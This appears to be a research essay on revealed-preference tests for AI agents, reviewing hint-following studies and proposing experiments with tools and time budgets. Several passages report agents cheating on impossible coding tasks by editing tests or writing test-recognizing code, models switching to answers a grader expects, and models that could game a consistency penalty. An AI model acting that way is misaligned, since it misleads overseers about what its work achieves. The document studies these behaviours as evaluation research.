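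For much of the range, a model's accuracy $a$ follows

$$\ln \frac{a}{1-a} \approx mC + nH + k,$$

where $C$ is the logarithm (to base 10) of the model's size or of the computation used to train it, $H$ is the share of the solution revealed, and $m$, $n$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the data. The full version allows accuracy to level off above 0 and below 1. An extra unit of $H$ has the same effect as $n/m$ extra units of $C$. If that ratio were 4, for example, revealing another quarter of the solution would help as much as training with ten times the computation.

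van Adrichem and colleagues use this relationship to forecast how larger models will perform. It could also help with a test of preferences, because it measures how far a hint moves a model's effective frontier. The results aren't a test of preferences themselves, since there was only one goal and a model that wanted the right answer had no reason to ignore the help.

### Hints that suggest an answer

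A hint that states the right answer makes that answer easy to give, but it also tells the model what someone else thinks. Comparing correct hints with wrong ones helps separate these effects, because a wrong hint can't help a model find the right answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) makes this comparison with medical questions. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini got 99% to 100% right when the hint was correct. When it was wrong, Claude gave the hinted answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Because the models followed most hints even when they were wrong, the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of what the models could work out themselves.

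*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) also varied the source and form of the hint. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, on 100 problems from a high school mathematics competition. The model got 17.5% right without a hint.

| Hint | Accuracy, correct hint | Accuracy, wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's answer | 47.9% | 18.9% |
| An answer labeled as restricted data | 70.8% | 10.0% |
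| A professor's expression with two operations | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| A professor's expression with four operations | 24.4% | 16.9% |

Giving GPT-4o a correct expression helped much less than giving it the answer, even though evaluating the expression produces the answer. Two hints with the same content can therefore have different effects on what a model achieves. GPT-4o may have ignored the expression or miscalculated it.

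The restricted answer helped GPT-4o more than the professor's answer did. If the model had avoided the restricted answer because it seemed forbidden, the professor's answer would have helped more. GPT-4o may have treated a leaked answer as more reliable than an opinion. Gemini 2 Flash got 94% right with the professor's answer and 92% with the restricted one, but these figures exclude replies in the wrong format, which were 29% and 47% of the total, respectively.

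A hint about grading can separate wanting to be right from wanting a high score. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of wrong hint. Averaged over the kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of runs. They switched in about 47% of runs when told that an automated grader expected that answer, but in only about 11% when told that they had given it in an earlier conversation.

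A model that cares about its score has a reason to give the answer the grader expects, even if it believes that answer is wrong. But a grading key is usually right, so a model that cares only about the truth may also switch to the key's answer. Young's results don't show which motive made a model switch. Reading the final answers wouldn't help much, because they often leave out the hint. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned it in their reasoning about 88% of the time but in their answers only 29% of the time.

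One way to remove the evidence from a hint is to attribute it to a source that knows nothing. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told three small models that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought an answer was correct. One model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." The professor had the most influence, but the dog had about as much as the friend.

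All three hints changed the models' answers in a regular way. If $\pi(j)$ is the probability that a model gives answer $j$ without a hint, its probability with a hint toward answer $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$\begin{cases} \pi(j)\, e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j = i, \\ \pi(j) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $\Delta = 2$, the hint raises the probability of an answer from 25% to about 71%. The other answers become less likely, but the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. Noisy choice would produce the same pattern if the hint added a fixed amount to the value of one answer and didn't change the values of the others. The formula doesn't show whether the added value comes from a belief that the answer is right or a wish to agree with the user.

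To find out whether the models were treating hints as evidence, Guo and colleagues told two of them how often the source was right. For a four-choice question and a source that is right with probability $r$, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, the correct adjustment is

$$\Delta = \log \frac{3r}{1-r}.$$

At $r = 0.25$ the source is no better than guessing and $\Delta$ is 0, but both models still moved toward its answer. They did so even when the source was supposedly never right, which should have ruled its answer out.

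A wish to agree with the user would explain why a model follows a useless hint, but not why the stated accuracy affects it so little. As the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, $\Delta$ should have risen by 5.89. It rose by 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and by 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B. These models may be bad at using such figures. They did move away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, so they understood a direct denial.

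Training may also have made following hints a habit. Guo and colleagues rewarded a toy model for choosing whatever answer a hint named, and it learned to follow even a source that supplied no information. They don't claim that this happened to the language models. The language models they tested had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, so larger ones may handle unreliable sources better.

### Tests that agents can't see or edit

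Zhong and colleagues also took options away from agents in their impossible tasks. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and still reduced cheating, especially for models like Claude Opus 4.1 that mostly cheated by editing the tests. Agents could still cheat in other ways, such as writing code that recognizes a particular test.

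These results are broadly what we would expect if an agent had a single preference ordering. An agent that cheats by editing tests has to do something else when it can no longer edit them, while an agent that already used another method can continue. The OpenAI models used more varied methods than Claude Opus 4.1, so removing one method should affect them less.

The cheating rate counts only successful attempts. In the read-only condition, Zhong and colleagues restored the original tests before scoring, so an edited test could no longer produce a pass. The rate would have fallen even if agents had tried to edit just as often. The fall therefore shows that agents had fewer ways to pass, but not what they preferred once editing stopped working. To learn that, an experimenter would have to see whether the agents that used to edit the tests now reported the problem, tried another trick or kept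 trying to edit.

Removing a tool can make an action harder without making it impossible, as happened by accident in Gomez's study. Three OpenAI models ran without the text editor because its format was incompatible with their software. They could still edit files from the command line, but they made only 1 of the 95 test edits in the main experiment. The extra effort may explain the low number, though Gomez notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing tool from that of other differences between model families.

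### Frontiers that cross

A short search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that changes an agent's tools so that its frontiers cross and then applies a revealed-preference test to the results. Of the closest work, Andrews supplies only the theory, while *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* only varies the tools and their prices. Each task in that paper is a single user query with a fixed budget. The agent has to plan well enough to answer the query, but it never has to give up one result to get more of another.

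Adding or removing one action usually makes one feasible set contain the other, so the frontiers don't cross. This limits what an experimenter can detect. Suppose an agent has 12 hours to fix bugs and write pages, first without tools and then with a debugger, and always uses all its time. If it fixes any bugs with the debugger, the same combination of bugs and pages would have taken more than 12 hours without it, so the agent can't have rejected that combination earlier. It violates WARP only if it fixes some bugs without the debugger and none with it. Swapping the debugger for a drafting tool makes the frontiers cross, and then an agent that divides its time between bugs and pages can also violate WARP.

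Existing studies also tend to measure how often an agent does one thing, such as exit, cheat or answer correctly, rather than how much of one result it gives up for another. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheats less when it can flag a faulty task, but they didn't measure how many other tasks it would leave unfinished to avoid cheating on one. Without a measure of what each agent could have achieved with each set of tools, the existing data can't be used for a GARP test afterwards.

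## What an experiment would need to separate the explanations

The missing experiment needs little more than the debugger and the drafting tool. An agent has 12 hours to divide between fixing bugs and writing pages. In some runs it has the debugger, so a bug takes 1 hour and a page takes 2. In others it has the drafting tool, so a bug takes 2 hours and a page takes 1. Each run starts afresh so that the agent can't copy an earlier choice, and the experimenter records how many bugs it fixed and pages it wrote. Before collecting data, the experimenter should work out whether this design could detect inconsistent choices.

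### How often the test would catch a random agent

The frontiers have to cross. If the experimenter compared runs without tools to runs with both tools, one frontier would lie entirely inside the other, and an agent that always used all its time couldn't violate WARP, however erratic its choices were.

The frontiers for the debugger and the drafting tool cross at 4 bugs and 4 pages. A violation requires that each choice was feasible with the other tool. With the debugger, the agent can write between 0 and 6 pages, and only combinations with at least 4 pages would also fit into 12 hours with the drafting tool. That is a third of the frontier. Likewise, only the third of the drafting tool's frontier with at least 4 bugs was within reach of the debugger. An agent that picks a point uniformly along each edge therefore violates WARP in $1/3 \times 1/3$, or 1 pair in 9. (The earlier figure of 8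 in 49 counted only whole bugs and pages.) In 20 independent pairs, the chance of at least one violation is

$$1 - (8/9)^{20} \approx 0.905.$$

A test's *power* against random choice is the probability that random choices would fail it. Bronars (1987) introduced this measure in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, and it is still the one economists use most. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) applied it to two experiments with people in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*. In one, where subjects divided money with a partner, random choices would have violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) 75% of the time, and 9% of subjects violated it. In the other, where subjects traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, random choices would have violated GARP 91% of the time, and 44% of subjects did. A smaller share of subjects violated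 GARP in the first experiment, but its test was also easier to pass.

To save runs, an experimenter could compare every debugger run with every drafting run. Three of each give nine comparisons, which would catch a random agent 50% of the time. The figure would be 65% if the comparisons were independent, but each run appears in three of them. In *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, Aizcorbe (1991) gives a simple formula for a lower bound, which Andreoni and colleagues describe as based on independent sets of comparisons.

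Another objection is that few real subjects choose uniformly at random. If the frontiers cross far from where subjects actually choose, a test can have high power against random choice and still miss the inconsistencies that occur. An alternative is to shuffle real choices between subjects and count how many of the resulting artificial subjects violate GARP.

Two consistent models illustrate the method. The first fixes 2 bugs and writes 5 pages with the debugger, then 2 bugs and 8 pages with the drafting tool. The second fixes 8 bugs and writes 2 pages with the debugger, then 5 bugs and 2 pages with the drafting tool. Pairing either model's debugger choice with either model's drafting choice gives four combinations. One of them, 2 bugs and 5 pages followed by 5 bugs and 2 pages, violates WARP, so the power is 25%, more than twice the figure for uniform choice. If both models had chosen 8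 bugs and 2 pages, then 2 bugs and 8 pages, the power would have been zero.

### Just enough time to repeat the old choice

The experimenter can adjust the hours so that the two frontiers cross at the agent's first choice. An agent that fixes 8 bugs and writes 2 pages in 12 hours with the debugger can't violate WARP in a second run with the drafting tool and 12 hours, because its first choice would now take 18. With 18 hours, that choice is just feasible. If the agent uses all 18, it can fix 8 bugs or fewer without violating WARP. If it fixes 9 and writes nothing, it violates WARP, because it turned down that combination in the first run, when it would have taken only 9 of the 12 hours. Kagel and Battalio used this kind of adjustment, called a compensated price change, with rats and pigeons.

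A random agent that fixed 8 bugs in the first run would fix more than 8 in the second with probability 1/9. The chance of fixing more bugs than in the first run is larger if the agent wrote more pages in that run. If it wrote $p$ pages with the debugger, the chance is $p/(24 - 3p)$, which averages about 28% over all the first choices a uniformly random agent might make. Seven compensated pairs therefore have about the same power as 20 pairs with a fixed 12 hours.

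Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2001), in *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, extend this to longer series by setting each budget so that the previous choice is just affordable. They prove that this series exposes a violation if any series with the same order of preference and the same starting choice would. The proof assumes that a larger budget never makes the consumer buy less of anything. It covers only one order and one starting choice at a time, so an experimenter with three sets of tools should run them in several orders and from several starting budgets.

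An agent can fix anywhere from 0 to 8 bugs in the second run and still satisfy WARP, but the claim that varied environments reveal an agent's goal implies a much narrower prediction. For example, the utility function $\sqrt{b} + \sqrt{p}$ fits the first choice exactly, and on the new frontier it is highest at 3 bugs and 12 pages. An agent that fixes 6 bugs and writes 6 pages satisfies WARP but isn't maximizing that function. Anyone who claims to have recovered an agent's reward should be able to predict its choice on a frontier they didn't use to infer the reward.

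### Controls for skill and suggestion

The 18-hour budget comes from the nominal frontier. An agent that can't use the drafting tool needs 2 hours for each page, so it would need 20 hours to fix 8 bugs and write 2 pages again. If it has only 18 hours and fixes 9 bugs, it hasn't rejected its old choice, because it didn't have time for it. To avoid mistaking this for a change in preference, the experimenter first measures the effective frontier, as *EconEvals* did at its two ends, and gives the agent the 20 hours it needs to repeat the old combination. If the agent then fixes 9 bugs and writes 1 page, lack of skill no longer explains the violation, since it could have done the same work in 11 hours with the debugger.

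Suggestion is harder to detect, because an agent that follows suggestions can still satisfy WARP. Consider an agent that treats any tool as a request and spends two-thirds of its time on whatever the tool is for. With the debugger, it fixes 8 bugs and writes 2 pages. With the drafting tool and 18 hours, it fixes 3 bugs and writes 12 pages. An agent maximizing $\sqrt{b} + \sqrt{p}$, where $b$ is bugs fixed and $p$ is pages written, would make the same choices. A tool that makes a result faster to produce usually also hints that someone wants that result, so following the hint looks the same as responding to the time saved.

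Three controls change the hint and leave the frontier where it was.

In the first control, the experimenter renames the debugger and describes only its inputs and outputs. The effect of tool names in PropensityBench suggests this control can matter a great deal.

The second condition is a placebo, a tool that is named like a debugger but shows the agent nothing it couldn't already see. An agent that believes the tool works will plan as if it had extra hours. Its choices will then reflect a mistake about what it can get done, rather than the influence of the tool's name. The experimenter should therefore tell the agent, before it plans, that the tool adds nothing.

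The third control is an announcement that the project has a debugger but it is switched off for this session. Suppose an agent without tools fixes 3 bugs and writes 3 pages, and after the announcement it fixes 4 and writes 2. Bugs take as long to fix as before, so a change in the time needed can't explain the shift. The agent might have learned something from the announcement, such as that the team cares about bugs. In that case it may still have a stable ranking, but one that depends on more than the numbers of bugs fixed and pages written.

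These comparisons need repeated runs. If the number of bugs varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, 30 runs with the announcement and 30 without would detect a shift of about 0.7 bugs four times out of five.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The first two rows concern an agent that, with access to the debugger, has already fixed 8 bugs and written 2 pages. "Limited skill" means the agent has a stable preference ordering but can't make full use of its tools.

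| Change | Stable ordering | Limited skill | Menu dependence | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool, 18 hours | At most 8 bugs | May fix more than 8 | Depends on what the tool suggests | More than 8 bugs in 1 run of 9 |
| Drafting tool, hours set by measurement | At most 8 bugs | At most 8 bugs | Depends on what the tool suggests | Sometimes more than 8 bugs |
| Debugger renamed | No change | No change if the agent uses it equally well | May change | No change in the spread |
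| Placebo that the agent knows to be useless | No change | No change | May change | No change in the spread |
| Debugger announced but switched off | No change | No change | May change | No change in the spread |
| Same run repeated | Nearly the same choice | Same plan, uneven results | Nearly the same choice | Choices all along the edge |

No single row separates all four explanations. An agent that passes the test in the second row could have a stable ordering or could be following suggestions, and the next three rows distinguish these. The last row identifies the random agent, which would otherwise look unaffected by all three controls. A real agent may combine these patterns. For example, it may have a stable ordering that an announcement shifts slightly.

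### When runs differ

Averaging an agent's runs before testing them can hide violations. On average, the uniformly random agent fixes 6 bugs and writes 3 pages with the debugger, and fixes 3 bugs and writes 6 pages with the drafting tool. These averages satisfy WARP and are the same as the choices of an agent that always divides its time equally. Blundell and colleagues describe the same problem in data on large groups of shoppers, where random individual choices average out to look like those of one sensible consumer.

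Averaging across runs can also create a violation. For example, an agent might choose at the start of each run, with equal probability, whether to put documentation or bugs first. If documentation comes first, it writes 6 pages and spends the remaining time on bugs, and if bugs come first, it fixes 6 bugs and spends the remaining time on pages.

| | Debugger | Drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation first | 0 bugs, 6 pages | 3 bugs, 6 pages |
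| Bugs first | 6 bugs, 3 pages | 6 bugs, 0 pages |
| Average | 3 bugs, 4.5 pages | 4.5 bugs, 3 pages |

Each priority on its own satisfies WARP. The averages violate it, since each would have taken only 10.5 hours with the other tool.

A random-utility test avoids averaging by checking whether the full distribution of choices could come from randomly drawn rankings. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) develops such a test for consumers who face different budgets, without limiting how much their tastes may differ. Here, runs would replace consumers. With the two 12-hour frontiers, no single ranking can lead to both more than 4 pages with the debugger and more than 4 bugs with the drafting tool. An agent therefore passes if the share of debugger runs that end with more than 4 pages and the share of drafting runs that end with more than 4 bugs add up to no more than 100%.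 The agent with two priorities passes because its shares add up to exactly 100%.

The uniformly random agent also passes, with shares of a third each. It would still pass with more runs or more straight frontiers. An agent that preferred to spend a certain fraction of its hours on bugs, with that fraction drawn at random for each run, would produce the same spread of choices as the random agent on every straight frontier. Separate runs therefore can't distinguish this kind of random choice from consistent choice by a randomly drawn ranking.

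Hoderlein and Stoye's *Revealed Preferences in a Heterogeneous Population* explains that separate samples for each budget only set limits on the share of consumers who violate WARP, because they don't show which choices belong to the same consumer. For the uniformly random agent, the limits are zero and one third. An experimenter could ask the agent to plan for both sets of tools in a single run, then have it carry out one of the plans, chosen at random. Each pair of plans would then come from the same draw. But an agent that sees both frontiers together might adjust one plan to fit the other, so this should supplement the separate runs, not replace them.

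A random-utility test used to take too long to be practical when there were many frontiers. Chang and colleagues, who tested language models on 8,807 menus, also built a faster method for budgets. On an existing data set with 25 budgets and three goods, the new method took 49 seconds, while the earlier one took about 9.6 hours.

With few data, almost any set of choices passes a test for consistency, so a pass is weak evidence that the agent is consistent. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test that assumes the consumer chooses at random, and rejects this only if the choices are closer to utility maximization than random choices would plausibly be. If the experiment is weakly designed, this test usually fails to show that the agent is consistent.

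### What the scores measure

When an agent violates GARP, the experimenter has to decide how much the violation matters, usually by using the CCEI, which measures how far budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that researchers read too much into this index. Many papers say that a consumer who scores 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. But waste implies that the consumer could have done equally well for less, and if no utility function fits the choices, it isn't clear what "equally well" means.

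Perhaps efficiency means getting the same results in less time. Suppose an agent fixes 2 bugs and writes 5 pages with the debugger, then fixes 4.5 bugs (the last one half finished) and writes 3 pages with the drafting tool. Its CCEI is 0.875, which suggests that it wasted 12.5% of its time. But producing each combination with the other tool would have taken 19.5 hours instead of 24, a saving of almost 19%.

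Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear meaning within each situation, as the saving available without changing what the agent wanted that time. Swapping results between situations ignores that the agent may have had reasons to want each result when it did. Their example is a household that buys more food during a festival even though prices are higher. Similarly, an agent might have good reason to write more pages just before a release, even if the drafting tool isn't available. Echenique accepts their wording as precise and objects mainly to the looser claims about waste.

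The second criticism matters more for comparing agents. The CCEI depends on the contradiction that is hardest to remove, so it may not reflect how often an agent contradicts itself. Suppose two agents each fix 2 bugs and write 5 pages whenever they have the debugger. With the drafting tool, the first agent fixes 2 bugs and writes 8 pages in nine runs out of ten, and fixes 5 bugs and writes 2 pages in the tenth. The second fixes 5 bugs and writes 2 pages every time. Both agents have a CCEI of 0.75. Echenique gives a similar example and another in which the agent with the less stable preferences gets the higher score. Also reporting the share of pairs of choices that violate WARP would distinguish the two agents here, since it is 10% for the first and 100% for the second.

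Scores from different sets of tools aren't comparable, even if the sets have equal power against random choice. With three goods, Echenique constructs two pairs of budgets that have indistinguishable power against simulated random choice. But a consumer who switches between the same two preferences scores about 0.2 on one pair and never violates WARP on the other.

The *money pump index* measures the total loss instead. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, imagine a trader who buys each combination when it is cheap and sells it to the consumer at the prices the consumer was willing to pay. For a cycle of choices $x_1, \dots, x_n$ made at costs $c_1, \dots, c_n$, with $x_{n+1} = x_1$, the index is

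$$\mathrm{MPI} = \frac{\sum_k c_k \cdot (x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_k c_k \cdot x_k}.$$

For the agent that chose 2 bugs and 5 pages, then 5 bugs and 2 pages, the trader would need 9 hours to produce each combination and would ask for 12 hours in return. Across both trades, the trader would gain 6 hours out of 24, or 25%.

The choice of index matters in the compensated design. The old choice always takes exactly the hours available in the second run, and the CCEI does not detect a violation when there is a tie of this kind. If the agent fixes 9 bugs in that run, the CCEI is 1, but the money pump index is $3/30$, or 10%. An experimenter who wants to use the CCEI can give the agent a little extra time. With 19 hours, an agent that fixes 9 bugs and writes 1 page gets a CCEI of about 0.95.

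Echenique and colleagues also use the index to test whether measurement error could explain a violation. This is useful for an agent because the hours per bug and per page are estimates. They assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that an extra unit of budget is worth the same in both situations. A consistent consumer's apparent loss then exceeds

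$$1.645 \times \sqrt{2}\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert\, \sigma$$

at most 5% of the time. For the agent that lost 6 hours, the two choices differ by 3 bugs and 3 pages, so the threshold is about $9.9\sigma$. If the hours per item are accurate to within a standard deviation of half an hour, the threshold is 4.9 hours and error is an unlikely explanation. At three-quarters of an hour it is 7.4, and the violation could be an artifact of poor timing. The test rejects too rarely, so failing to reach the threshold doesn't show that the agent is consistent.

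When applied to two years of supermarket purchases by 494 households, the method showed a typical loss of about 6% of food spending, which errors in the recorded prices could explain. Counting violations alone would have made the households look much less consistent, because 396 of them violated GARP at some point.

### Training on the test

In a paper revised in August 2026, Andrews proposes using violations of this kind to train models as well as to evaluate them. A program generates budgets, the model chooses, and the program calculates $1 - \mathrm{CCEI}$. During training, the developer adds this number to the model's loss. Andrews also proposes similar penalties for inconsistent probabilities and for choices under uncertainty.

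The CCEI suits this purpose because, unlike the money pump index, it changes smoothly as the model's choices change. It can miss a violation, but Andrews's lemma shows that random prices prevent this. A miss requires a tie, in which an earlier choice would use up exactly the whole of a later budget. For example, if the agent earlier chose 4 bugs and 4 pages and now has 12 hours, a tie requires the hours per bug and per page to add up to exactly 3. This has probability zero when the experimenter draws both from continuous distributions. Without ties, the option passed over in each comparison of a contradictory cycle would have used less than the whole budget, so the CCEI must fall below 1.

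The lemma also requires the budget to be fixed or drawn independently of the prices. This rules out compensated budgets, because they are designed to create ties. An experimenter could therefore calculate the CCEI from one series with random prices and a fixed number of hours, and count violations in a separate series with compensated budgets. Random prices are easy to set in a prompt. With real tools, the experimenter could deduct a random number of units from the budget for each call, but would then have to measure how many units the agent uses on each bug and page.

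Andrews advises keeping different roles in separate batches, but different wordings of the same problem belong in the same batch, and a contradiction between them counts as a violation. In this experiment, the agent would be the maintainer of the same project in every run, and the experimenter would pool runs that use the debugger's original name with runs that use its new one. If the name changes the agent's choices, the pooled choices can fail GARP even if each set passes on its own.

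There is some evidence that training of this kind can work. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues (2025) in which training a model to forecast real events also reduced contradictions between its forecasts, although the training didn't target them. He also cites Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), who improved a model's predictions of consumer choices by training it on artificial data that satisfied GARP. Neither study trained an agent to satisfy GARP in its own choices.

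Training on the test would make a pass harder to interpret. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to follow a simple rule, such as always dividing the time equally. That rule gives 6 bugs and 3 pages with the debugger, 3 bugs and 6 pages with the drafting tool, and a perfect score on every set of straight frontiers. A model might learn to apply the rule to prompts that look like budget problems, but still behave as erratically as before when it has real bugs to fix. A high score on the kind of problem used in training would then be weak evidence of how it behaves as an agent.

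If the training did make the model consistent everywhere, a pass would accurately describe how the model now behaves, but it would no longer be evidence that models develop stable preferences without such pressure. The penalty also doesn't favor any particular ordering of preferences, so two training runs could produce equally consistent models with different preferences. The penalty's role isn't a reason to call the resulting preferences unreal, since all of a model's preferences come from training of some kind, but researchers would need to know about it before drawing conclusions about where the preferences came from.

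A failed consistency test would be even more informative after training against contradictions, because a model that still contradicts itself probably has no preference ordering that covers the case. To keep passes informative too, a developer could train only on budgets stated in prompts and reserve real tools for evaluation. Curved frontiers, such as the template generator's, are particularly useful for this because the hours a page takes depend on how many pages the agent writes. The developer could also test a copy of the model from before the training with the same tools, to measure how much of the trained model's consistency came from the penalty.
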